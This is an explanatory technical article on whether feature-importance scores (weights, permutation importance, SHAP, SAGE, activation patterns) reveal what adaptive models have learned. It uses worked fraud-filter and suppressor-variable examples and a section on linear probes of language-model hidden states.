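# Does feature importance from adaptive models reveal what the model has learned?

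## What do feature importance scores and adaptive models consist of?

Feature importance is a family of scores that measure how much each input matters to a predictive model. A feature is one measured input, such as the amount of a card payment, and the model uses its features to compute an output, such as a probability of fraud. Analysts compute the scores because the most accurate models on large datasets tend to be too complex for even specialists to read directly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed the widely used method SHAP for that reason. Feature importance measures how much a feature matters across a whole set of cases, while an attribution measures how much it contributed to one particular output.

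An adaptive model is one whose parameters, the numbers set in training, keep changing after people start using it. Fraud detection is a common example because customers and fraudsters both change their habits. At any given moment the model is a fixed function, and an importance score describes that function on a particular set of data. People often read more into the resulting ranking, treating it as an account of what the model has learned over time or even of how fraud works. How accurate that interpretation is depends on what the scores measure and how the parameters got their values.

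### A fraud filter that changes with each labelled payment

A bank's fraud filter might use two features. *Amount* is how far a payment is above or below the card's usual spending, and *distance* is how far the shop is from the places where the cardholder normally pays. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, so an average payment has the value zero on each. The filter is a linear classifier: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability of fraud.

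$$p=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The pair $(w_1,w_2)$ is the weight vector, and the sum inside the brackets is the log-odds. A working filter would also have a constant term because fraud is rare, but this example omits it to keep the arithmetic short.

Once the bank knows whether payment $t$ was fraudulent ($y=1$) or genuine ($y=0$), the filter takes one step of online gradient descent:

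$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,(p_t-y_t)\,x_t$$

Here $p_t-y_t$ is the error and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) presents this rule in describing the system Google used to predict clicks on search ads, where a model could have billions of weights. The paper gives $1/\sqrt{t}$ as an example of a learning-rate schedule. With that schedule, the rate is 0.2 at the 25th payment.

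Suppose the weights stand at $(0.5, 0.4)$ when that payment arrives, with amount 2 and distance 1. The log-odds are $0.5\times2+0.4\times1=1.4$, and the filter puts the probability of fraud at 0.802. Then the cardholder confirms the purchase. The label is 0, the error is 0.802, and the weights move:

$$(0.5,\;0.4)-0.2\times0.802\times(2,\;1)=(0.179,\;0.240)$$

An identical payment would now get a probability of 0.645. Had the payment been fraudulent, the error would have been only −0.198 and the weights would have risen only slightly, to $(0.579, 0.440)$. The weight on amount moved twice as far as the weight on distance because amount had twice the value in this payment. The weight on a feature with the value zero would not have moved. This one genuine purchase also reversed the order of the weights, so distance now has a larger weight than amount.

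McMahan and colleagues' production system added two refinements that affect how its weights should be interpreted. Each feature has its own learning rate, which shrinks as evidence on that feature accumulates. The weight of a rare feature therefore still moves in large steps when the weight of a common one has nearly settled. A penalty also keeps weakly supported weights at exactly zero.

Online updating changes the model after every label, so it can go no faster than the labels arrive. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) point out that a bank learns whether a card payment was fraudulent only after days or weeks, unless the cardholder notices and reports it. Many firms therefore prefer periodic retraining, in which they store payments until enough labels have arrived, then fit a new model or update the old one on the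 whole batch. Amekoe and colleagues compared the two methods on about 6.5 million real bank transfers, fewer than one in a thousand of them fraudulent, and found that online updating predicted no better than retraining in batches. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) retrains monthly on all the data gathered so far.

Fine-tuning is a third way for parameters to change. A developer first trains a model on a large dataset for a similar task, then continues training it on a smaller dataset for the target task. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) places this procedure among the settings where the data distribution changes. For example, a bank might start with a filter trained on payments from many banks and continue training it on its own payments.

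How one snapshot relates to the next depends on the procedure. In online updating, consecutive weight vectors differ by the update from a single payment. If the bank retrains from scratch, the old and new weights are separate fits to overlapping data. A fine-tuned filter starts from weights trained on data from other people's customers, and some of those weights may barely change during fine-tuning.

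### The scores, and what each one requires

Four labelled payments are enough to compute all of the common scores by hand. The weights are those from before the update, $(0.5, 0.4)$.

| Payment | Amount | Distance | Outcome | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | fraud | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | fraud | 0.9 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | genuine | −0.3 |
| D | −2 | −1.5 | genuine | −1.6 |

The simplest score is the weight $w_j$ itself, or its size $|w_j|$. Computing it requires only the model's parameters, not payment data or labels. By this measure, amount scores slightly higher than distance (0.5 versus 0.4).

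Permutation importance is the increase in the model's error when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the examples. In the notation of Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, with $L$ for the loss (the measure of error), $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ for all the others:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(X))\big]$$

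For a filter that outputs a probability $p$ of fraud, the usual loss is $-\log p$ if the payment was fraud and $-\log(1-p)$ if it was genuine, which penalizes confident mistakes most. The average loss over the four payments is 0.348. Reversing the column of amounts, so that A gets −2 and D gets 2, raises it to 1.018, so the importance of the amounts is the increase, 0.670. Reversing the distances raises it only to 0.468, an importance of 0.120. In practice, an analyst averages over many random shuffles. The two weights are nearly equal, but the importances differ greatly because the amounts in this sample vary more and match the outcomes more closely. To compute permutation importance, an analyst needs inputs, labels, and a model they can run.

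The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are features. Someone first has to choose a value function $v(S)$, which states what a set $S$ of features achieves when the others are missing. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is its average contribution over all orders $R$ in which the $d$ features could join:

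$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_R\cup\{j\})-v(S_R)\big]$$

where $S_R$ is the set of features that joined before $j$. The values always add up to the difference between having all the features and having none. What data the calculation requires depends entirely on $v$, and the choice of $v$ is where SHAP and SAGE part ways.

SHAP explains one output at a time. Its value function is the output one would expect knowing only some of the features of the payment in question, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the whole calculation collapses into

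$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$$

Both features average zero in the table, so payment B gets attributions of 0.5 for amount and 0.4 for distance, which sum to its log-odds of 0.9. Analysts commonly rank features by the average absolute size of their attributions over many inputs. For the four payments, these averages are 0.75 for amount and 0.30 for distance. The online update above reversed the order of the weights, but amount still ranks first with the new weights, averaging 0.27 to distance's 0.18.

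SHAP requires the model and its inputs but not the outcome labels, because it describes the filter's output whether or not that output is correct. A bank can therefore compute it as soon as a payment comes in. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses this property to monitor a deployed model before any labels exist. An analyst who wants the average over fraudulent payments only still needs labels to identify those payments.

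SHAP has two versions, which treat correlated features differently. The observational version fills in missing features with values that are typical given the known ones, while the interventional version draws them independently of the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two on health-survey records of 25,535 people, using a linear model that predicted death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, so interventional SHAP gave it an attribution of zero, but observational SHAP gave it a nonzero attribution because it correlates with waist circumference and other features that the model did use. However, the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur.

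SAGE applies the Shapley value to the model's loss over a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the worth of a set of features as the reduction in loss that the model achieves with them, compared with its average prediction:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\big]$$

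Here $f_S$ is the model with the features outside $S$ averaged out. For the four payments, with features averaged out in the log-odds, amount alone reduces the loss by 0.299, distance alone by 0.083, and the two together by 0.345. Amount contributes 0.299 if added first and $0.345-0.083=0.262$ if added second, so its SAGE value is the average, 0.281. Distance gets 0.064. Covert and colleagues also show that SAGE equals the average of SHAP values computed on the loss instead of the output, which is why it needs labels, unlike ordinary SHAP.

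If we swap the labels on all four payments, so that A and B are genuine and C and D are fraud, the filter is wrong about every one. The average SHAP sizes stay at 0.75 and 0.30, but permutation importance and SAGE turn negative for both features, because the filter would now do better without either feature's information.

SAGE can also assign importance to features that the model does not use, as Chen and colleagues found with body mass index. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), Shapley values may do this merely because those features correlate with ones that matter. SAGE is also difficult to compute. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such scores, notes that an exact answer requires every possible subset of features, or $2^p$ subsets for $p$ features. The bank-transfer data of Amekoe and colleagues,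 for example, have 18 features and hence 262,144 subsets. Practical tools therefore use sampling, and incremental estimators exist for data streams.

### Two ways for the data to change

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors into two parts, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, and either part can change. In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$, the relation of outcome to inputs, stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on sunny days. Snow changes the pictures but not what counts as a car. In concept drift, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes. If thieves who used to spend far from the victim's home start shopping nearby, the probability of fraud changes for payments of the same amount and distance.

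Here, "concept drift" means a change in $P(y\mid x)$. Hinder and colleagues use the term more broadly for any change in the distribution, and call a change in $P(y\mid x)$ real drift and a change in $P(x)$ virtual drift.

The inputs of card payments shift with the calendar. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) took 92 days of Belgian shop payments and, for each pair of days, trained a classifier to tell which day a payment came from. Where it succeeded, the two days differed. The days fell into four groups that nearly matched working days, Saturdays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. Because the classifier used only inputs, the result doesn't show whether the chance of fraud for a given payment stayed constant, as strict covariate shift requires. It may well have changed too. If honest families travel more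 in the school holidays and thieves do not, distant payments become both more common and less suspicious. Telling a change in inputs from a change in the chance of fraud typically takes labels (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026), which fraud teams have to wait for.

### What "the model has learned" can mean

Someone who sees a feature importance ranking and concludes that a fraud filter "has learned that distance matters" could be making a claim about the filter's state when the ranking was computed, about how the filter reached that state, or about fraud itself.

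If the sentence is about the snapshot, it means that the filter's output or accuracy currently depends on distance. This dependence is called reliance. Anyone with access to the filter can test it by changing a payment's distance and watching the output, without a record of past payments.

As a claim about history, it means that past payments pushed the filter towards using distance. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate the two questions by name: feature attribution traces an output to the input's features, and data attribution traces it to the examples in the training data. For a model that trains on a sequence, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define the influence of an example $z^*$ by deleting it from the one step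 $t_s$ at which training used it and letting every later step run again:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(t_s)}(z^*;z^{\text{val}})=\ell(\theta_T',z^{\text{val}})-\ell(\theta_T,z^{\text{val}})$$

Here $\theta_T$ are the final parameters, $\theta_T'$ the final parameters of the run without the example, and $z^{\text{val}}$ is a test case. If the genuine purchase at step 25 is deleted, the fraud filter continues from $(0.5, 0.4)$ instead of $(0.179, 0.240)$, which slightly changes every later error and therefore every later step. At step 100, the same purchase would have moved the same weights half as far, because the learning rate would have fallen to 0.1. Wang and colleagues estimated influence across the training of a language model with 410 million parameters and found that it was high for a brief opening period, low for a long middle stretch, and rose again towards the end. A fraud filter may not follow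 the same pattern, but its weights also don't record when each example arrived. A weight of zero could result from a feature that never occurred in the stream, from upward and downward pushes that cancelled out, or from a penalty that held the weight down.

As a claim about fraud, the sentence means that distance and fraud are associated in the world, whatever any filter does. Ewald and colleagues distinguish association on its own from association given other features. If the outcome is whether two independent coin flips differ, neither flip alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. Conversely, the payment amount in dollars is associated with fraud if the amount in euros is, but it adds next to nothing once the euro amount is known. Neither kind of association is the same as causation. In an example from Barboza and colleagues, severely ill patients are more likely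 to get a treatment and less likely to recover, so a change in how many patients are severely ill can alter the association between treatment and recovery while the effect of the treatment stays the same.

A ranking can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with two identical features, both unrelated to the outcome, and a model that subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, so the features have no effect on any prediction. Shuffling one of them stops the copies from cancelling and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, giving a permutation importance of 2. This score correctly describes the snapshot, whose output does change when one copy changes alone, but it would be wrong to read it as evidence that the feature is associated with the outcome. Suppressors, features that help a model by cancelling noise in another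 feature, are a similar but less artificial case.

After its update, the fraud filter gives distance the larger weight because the last payment, which was genuine, pushed both weights down, and distance had the smaller value in that payment. A reader could easily mistake the larger weight for a sign that recent frauds had taken place far from home. Concept drift can also make the weights a poor guide to current fraud. If thieves begin to shop near their victims' homes, the filter will keep relying on distance until enough new labels arrive, so even an accurate description of the filter will give an outdated picture of fraud during that time.

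Chen and colleagues showed in two experiments that which version of SHAP gives the better ranking depends on the purpose. In the first, they took a model that predicted loan defaults, reset an applicant's top-ranked features to their averages, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell far more with the interventional ranking, because that version credits only features that the model uses. In the second, they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and looked for those genes in the ranking. The observational version recovered more of them, because it also credits genes that the fitted model did not use but that correlate with ones it did.

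## What does a weight vector say about a model that has stopped changing?

Weights are easiest to interpret in a linear model that has stopped changing. The model's output is a weighted sum, so if feature $j$ has weight $w_j$, the output changes by exactly $w_j$ when that feature rises by one unit and all the other features stay the same. Both conditions can mislead a reader, because whoever recorded the data chose the unit, and in real data the other features may rarely stay the same when one changes.

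### Units and standardising

The fraud filter had weights of 0.5 on amount and 0.4 on distance, with both features in standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 80 euros for amounts and 50 kilometres for distances, a filter that takes euros and kilometres makes the same predictions with weights of $0.5/80=0.00625$ and $0.4/50=0.008$, plus a constant to account for the averages. Distance now has the larger weight. If the bank records distances in metres, the distance weight drops to 0.000008 and amount has the larger weight again. Multiplying a feature by $k$ divides its weight by $k$, so the product $w_jx_j$ and the predicted probability of fraud for every payment stay the same.

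Standardising removes this dependence on units. The standardised weight is $w_j\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation in its original units, and it is the same whether the feature is measured in metres or kilometres. SHAP and permutation importance don't depend on units either. For a linear model, the SHAP formula $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$ multiplies the weight by a difference in the feature's own units, so the units cancel. Permutation importance uses the model's predictions rather than its weights.

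However, the standard deviation is calculated from a sample of payments, so a standardised weight can change even when the filter doesn't. If the standard deviation of distance doubles to 100 kilometres in the school holidays, the standardised weight for distance rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Distance then ranks above amount, although the filter still multiplies each kilometre by 0.008. Anyone comparing standardised weights from two months should use the same standard deviations for both.

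Units can also affect training, because many training procedures penalise large weights. A distance in metres needs only a tiny weight, so the penalty barely affects it, but the same distance in kilometres needs a weight a thousand times larger. The two fitted models will then differ in their predictions as well as their weights. Standardising features before training applies the penalty equally to all of them. This is a reasonable convention, but it is still a choice that affects the weights.

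Standardising handles one feature at a time, so it does nothing about features that move together. That is the more serious obstacle.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Amount, in the fraud example, is already a difference: the payment minus the card's usual spending. Suppose the bank had given the filter the two ingredients separately. Let $d$ be the cardholder's usual level of spending and $s$ the excess of this payment over that level. The filter receives

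$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,$$

that is, the size of the payment and the usual level. All quantities have an average of zero, and $s$ and $d$ are independent with variance 1. To keep the algebra exact, let the outcome be the excess $s$ itself instead of a fraud label. The weights $(1,-1)$ then predict it perfectly, because $x_1-x_2=s$, and no other weights do.

The usual level $x_2$ is a suppressor, meaning that it is unrelated to the outcome on its own but very useful alongside $x_1$. Someone who knows only that a cardholder usually spends a lot can't tell whether this payment is excessive. The best linear prediction from the payment alone is $x_1/2$, with a mean squared error of 0.5, and adding the usual level reduces the error to zero.

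Permutation importance gives the suppressor a substantial score. Shuffling $x_1$ replaces it with the value $s'+d'$ from some other payment, so the error becomes

$$(s'+d')-d-s,$$

the sum of four independent terms with variance 1 each. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 4. Shuffling $x_2$ produces the error $(s+d)-d'-s=d-d'$, with a mean square of 2. The permutation importances are therefore 4 and 2.

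The weight of −1 and the importance of 2 both describe the model correctly. Raising $x_2$ by one while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by one. But it would be wrong to infer that heavy spenders are less likely to make excessive payments. The two are unrelated in these data, so both the sign and the size of the weight are misleading about their relationship.

### From weights to activation patterns

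Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) raised this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their example, one electrode picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both electrodes get weights of equal size. These weights work for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because it only has to decode the signal accurately, but a surgeon who used them to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

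Their remedy is to turn the model around. The fitted model is a backward model, or filter: it computes an estimate $\hat s=w^\top x$ from the features. The corresponding forward model describes how each feature varies with that estimate:

$$x=a\,\hat s+\varepsilon,$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. The vector $a$ is the activation pattern. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}(x,\hat s)=a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$. Since $\hat s=w^\top x$, the left side equals $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, and so

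$$a=\frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}.$$

In the spending example, $x_1$ has variance 2, $x_2$ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share $d$. The estimate $\hat s$ equals $s$, so its variance is 1:

$$a=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2-1\\1-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern is zero on the suppressor, as it should be if the question is which features carry the signal.

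A suppressor can even have the largest weight. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes whose averages differ in $x_1$ but not in $x_2$, with correlated noise in the two features. The class label's correlation is 0.83 with $x_1$, 0.04 with $x_2$, and 0.92 with the output of the optimal linear classifier. That classifier gives the uninformative feature, $x_2$, twice the weight of $x_1$. The pattern is again proportional to $(1,0)$.

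Weights and patterns agree, up to an overall scale, when the features are standardised and uncorrelated, because $\Sigma$ is then the identity matrix. The more the features correlate, the less a reader can assume about the pattern from the weights. The pattern also depends on units, but in the opposite direction from the weights. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies the pattern's entry for distance by a thousand.

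Haufe and colleagues show that, for a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the outcome. Anyone can compute that covariance without fitting a model, so in this case the pattern is a fact about the data. For other models, the pattern describes how the features vary with the model's output, which matches their relation to the outcome only to the extent that the output tracks the outcome.

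The spending example shows how much this matters for a model that has not finished learning. Suppose the filter starts with weights $(1,0)$ and moves gradually to $(1,-1)$:

| Weights | Activation pattern |
|---|---|
| $(1,\;0)$ | $(1,\;0.5)$ |
| $(1,\;-0.5)$ | $(1.2,\;0.4)$ |
| $(1,\;-1)$ | $(1,\;0)$ |

At the start, the model doesn't use the usual level of spending, but that feature's entry in the activation pattern is 0.5 because it correlates with the payment, which the model does use. The entry shrinks to zero as the model comes to rely on the feature, so an activation pattern is a poor measure of reliance. A suppressor's entry also reaches zero only once the model cancels the noise completely, which a penalty on large weights may prevent.

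### Which other scores credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of importance methods do with a suppressor. They used two classes with an informative feature $x_1$ and a suppressor $x_2$, and derived the optimal weights

$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

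where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features, $c$ is the correlation of that noise, and $\alpha$ only sets the overall length. The suppressor's weight grows with the correlation and with the noise in the informative feature, so it can change over time while the suppressor remains unrelated to the outcome.

Most of the methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score. For a linear model, the gradient of the output is the weight vector, so methods that build on gradients have the same problem. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, recovers roughly the same weights. Permutation importance gives the suppressor $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, which is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated or absent. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would flip a decision, also change the suppressor. In the spending example, the smallest change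 that brings the output to zero moves a payment from $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$, which lowers the payment and raises the cardholder's usual spending.

The scores below for the spending example come from each method's definition. The SHAP rows show average sizes. Those rows and the last row are calculated assuming that $s$ and $d$ follow normal distributions.

| Score | Payment $x_1$ | Usual level $x_2$ |
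|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Covariance with the outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| SHAP, interventional | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| SHAP, observational | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| SAGE, missing features drawn independently | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, missing features inferred from known ones | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The observational version of SHAP gives the suppressor importance even though it accounts for the correlations in the data, and Wilming and colleagues found the same in their setting. Learning a cardholder's usual level doesn't change the expected output while the payment is unknown, but changes it a great deal once the payment is known. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so the usual level receives credit. The zero in the first SAGE row is also an average over both orders. Using the usual level without the payment makes predictions worse by 1, and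 adding it after the payment makes them better by 1.

Besides the activation pattern, a few other methods gave the suppressor exactly zero in Wilming and colleagues' analysis. One averages the model's output over all cases that share a value of $x_2$ and checks whether the average varies with $x_2$. In the spending example, that average is zero at every level of usual spending. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data, but observational SHAP also uses those correlations and doesn't give the suppressor zero.

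Their analysis covers only two features and a linear model, and it defines an important feature as one statistically associated with the outcome. A larger benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found similar failures in experiments, also on linear data. The definition is also open to dispute, because it would exclude both coin flips in the earlier example, which determine the outcome only together.

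### Should an explanation credit a suppressor?

One answer is that an explanation of a model should report what the model does with its inputs, and that a suppressor's score is therefore justified. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the clearest basis for this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, although they were writing about how SHAP should treat missing features, not about suppressors. They treat the model as a causal system in which the inputs cause the output. Explaining an output then means asking what would happen to it if someone changed one input and left the rest alone. The explanation doesn't depend on how the features relate to each other outside the model.

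Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where the two features are always equal and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 0.5. Observational SHAP assigns half of that excess to $x_2$, while interventional SHAP assigns it none. They conclude that the observational version is conceptually wrong, even though the original justification of SHAP uses it.

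This kind of explanation is useful in practice. If an engineer at the bank saw the activation pattern $(1,0)$ and deleted the usual level from the filter's inputs, the mean squared error would rise from 0 to 1. Refitting the filter on the payment alone would reduce it only to 0.5. A fault in the database that supplies the usual levels would do similar damage, so the engineer would need to know that the filter depends on them.

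The objection is that people want explanations for other purposes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that checking a model against expert knowledge, finding new scientific relations and choosing what to change in the world all require important features to be associated with the outcome. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to correct for the baseline. A doctor who sees age ranked near the top could mistake it for a risk factor, or distrust a model that works correctly.

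They also question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. In the spending example, suppose a cardholder gets a better job and starts to spend more on everything. The usual level and each payment both rise by one, so the output stays the same. The output is statistically independent of the usual level. If a software error instead adds one to the stored usual level, the output falls by one, and this is the effect that the weight of −1 describes. Janzing and colleagues make the same distinction between the real features of an object and the inputs that someone plugs into the algorithm, but for them only the inputs matter.

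In a fairness audit, a regulator might object to a weight on usual spending because usual spending is a proxy for income. But with weights $(1,0)$, the filter's output would have a correlation of 0.71 with usual spending, so wealthy cardholders' normal grocery purchases would look suspicious. The weight of −1 removes that correlation. If the payment and the usual level were independent, the same weights $(1,-1)$ would instead introduce a dependence on usual spending. Haufe and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that weights alone can't distinguish these cases. An auditor also needs to know how the features vary together.

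Chen and colleagues, whose two experiments supported different versions of SHAP, argue that an explanation can be true to the model or true to the data, depending on its purpose. The choice of model also matters. In their simulations of drug response, the observational version did better when they fitted the model with the Lasso, a penalty that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they switched to the Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, the interventional version spread the credit over those genes too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions a source of controversy.

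Janzing and colleagues seem right about what a model now computes, and a suppressor's weight correctly describes that computation, though it is wrong as a description of how features relate to the outcome. Observational SHAP values are labeled "true to the data", but they credit suppressors too, so the label is less useful than it looks.

### How far apart weights and patterns are in practice

In the two-feature examples, the gap between weights and pattern follows from how the examples were built. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured this gap in 150 probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. A probe is a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text. These numbers are the probe's features, and they are heavily correlated.

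They took states from two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, while the models reasoned step by step about a question. They copied each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right. The probes, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers per model, predicted this from the state alone. At the main layer, a probe ranked a successful state above an unsuccessful one 84% of the time on average for LLaMA and 80% for Qwen.

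For each probe, Mehrafarin and Konstas converted the weights from standardised features back to the original scale, computed the activation pattern, and measured the cosine between the two vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The median cosine was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, which correspond to angles of roughly 73 and 77 degrees. The cosine is 0.71 in the spending example and 0.45 in Haufe and colleagues' example with weights in the ratio 1 to 2. An analyst who used these probes' weights to describe how successful and unsuccessful states differ would be mostly wrong.

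The pattern, by contrast, was almost identical to the difference between the average successful state and the average unsuccessful one, with a median cosine of 0.99. This is expected from the least-squares result, because for two classes the covariance with the outcome points along the difference of the averages. These probes minimised a different loss with a penalty, so the match wasn't guaranteed, but it suggests that the researchers learned little from the pattern beyond what they could have learned from the two averages.

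The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Each probe had five versions, each trained without a different fifth of the questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the two least similar versions of each probe and found a median cosine similarity between weights of 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, against 0.99 for the patterns. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so fully separate data would probably produce larger differences.

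*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a stricter test that splits the data into halves by topic. For English text in one model, agreement between halves was 0.858 for differences of averages and 0.516 for probe weights. In one Hausa comparison the figures were 0.399 and 0.254, but the advantage was uncertain because the interval for the difference ran from −0.380 to 0.671. In one Yoruba comparison, neither method found a direction that was consistent between halves (0.105 and −0.016). The test also used a fixed penalty and did not choose layers to favour the probes.

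Some of the pattern's stability comes from how it is calculated. Two probes can have quite different weights in directions along which the states hardly vary and still produce nearly the same outputs. Multiplying by the covariance matrix shrinks the weights in exactly those directions. Unstable weights therefore don't imply unstable predictions, and a change in weights after retraining may be very weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

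Here too, whether to use the weights or the pattern depends on the purpose. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that separates true sentences from false ones from the direction along which a state has to move to get from "Grass is green" to "Grass is not green". The two directions are the same only if no other feature correlates with truth. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a single adjustable parameter to move gradually from the weights to the pattern. When the purpose was to specify a concept to a model, results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, improved steadily the closer the method moved to the pattern.

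A stable direction may still have little influence on what a model does. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated a LLaMA model's state towards a direction built from the same question's successful and unsuccessful states. This raised accuracy from 46% to 85% on prompts that ask for only the answer, although the model first wrote out a few short steps where it had to compute the answer. Accuracy stayed at 46% when they used an average of these directions over a whole task.

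### Patterns for non-linear models

The formula $\Sigma w$ needs a single weight vector, which a neural network doesn't have. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the formula with a method called PatternLocal, which explains one output at a time.

The method starts with an existing technique such as LIME, which varies the input, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear model with weights $w$ that imitates the network near that input. PatternLocal then goes back to the training data and gives each example a weight $\Pi$ according to how close it is to the input in question. Finally, it measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output $\tilde y=w^\top x$ among those neighbours:

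$$a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi(x,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi(\tilde y)+\lambda}.$$

The term $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few neighbours. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde y$ instead of the true outcome because using the true outcome would explain the task rather than the network.

One demonstration of the method has two signals and one source of noise. The features are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the outcome is whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, so it needs $x_3$ only to remove the noise. Its local weights differ between inputs but always satisfy $w_1-w_2+w_3=0$. The covariance of $x_3$ with the local output is $\sigma_d^2(w_1-w_2+w_3)$, where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the noise, so the method gives the suppressor, $x_3$, a score of zero. LIME and gradients give it a nonzero score for almost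 every input.

That derivation uses the covariances of the whole population, although the formula requires those among the neighbours. The difference can be large. In the linear spending example, with normally distributed data and a bell-shaped neighbourhood whose standard deviation is 1, the pattern is proportional to $(2,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the features within it become nearly uncorrelated and the pattern approaches the weights. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor but averages over regions where the network may behave differently.

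Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images made by placing simple shapes on a noisy background, so they knew which pixels were informative. On the non-linear tasks, it located those pixels better than the other explanation methods. Two simple edge detectors, which don't use the network, matched or beat it on only one of these tasks, in which the shapes moved and rotated on smoothly varying noise. On brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions more closely than LIME's in the examples shown, and the edge detectors failed.

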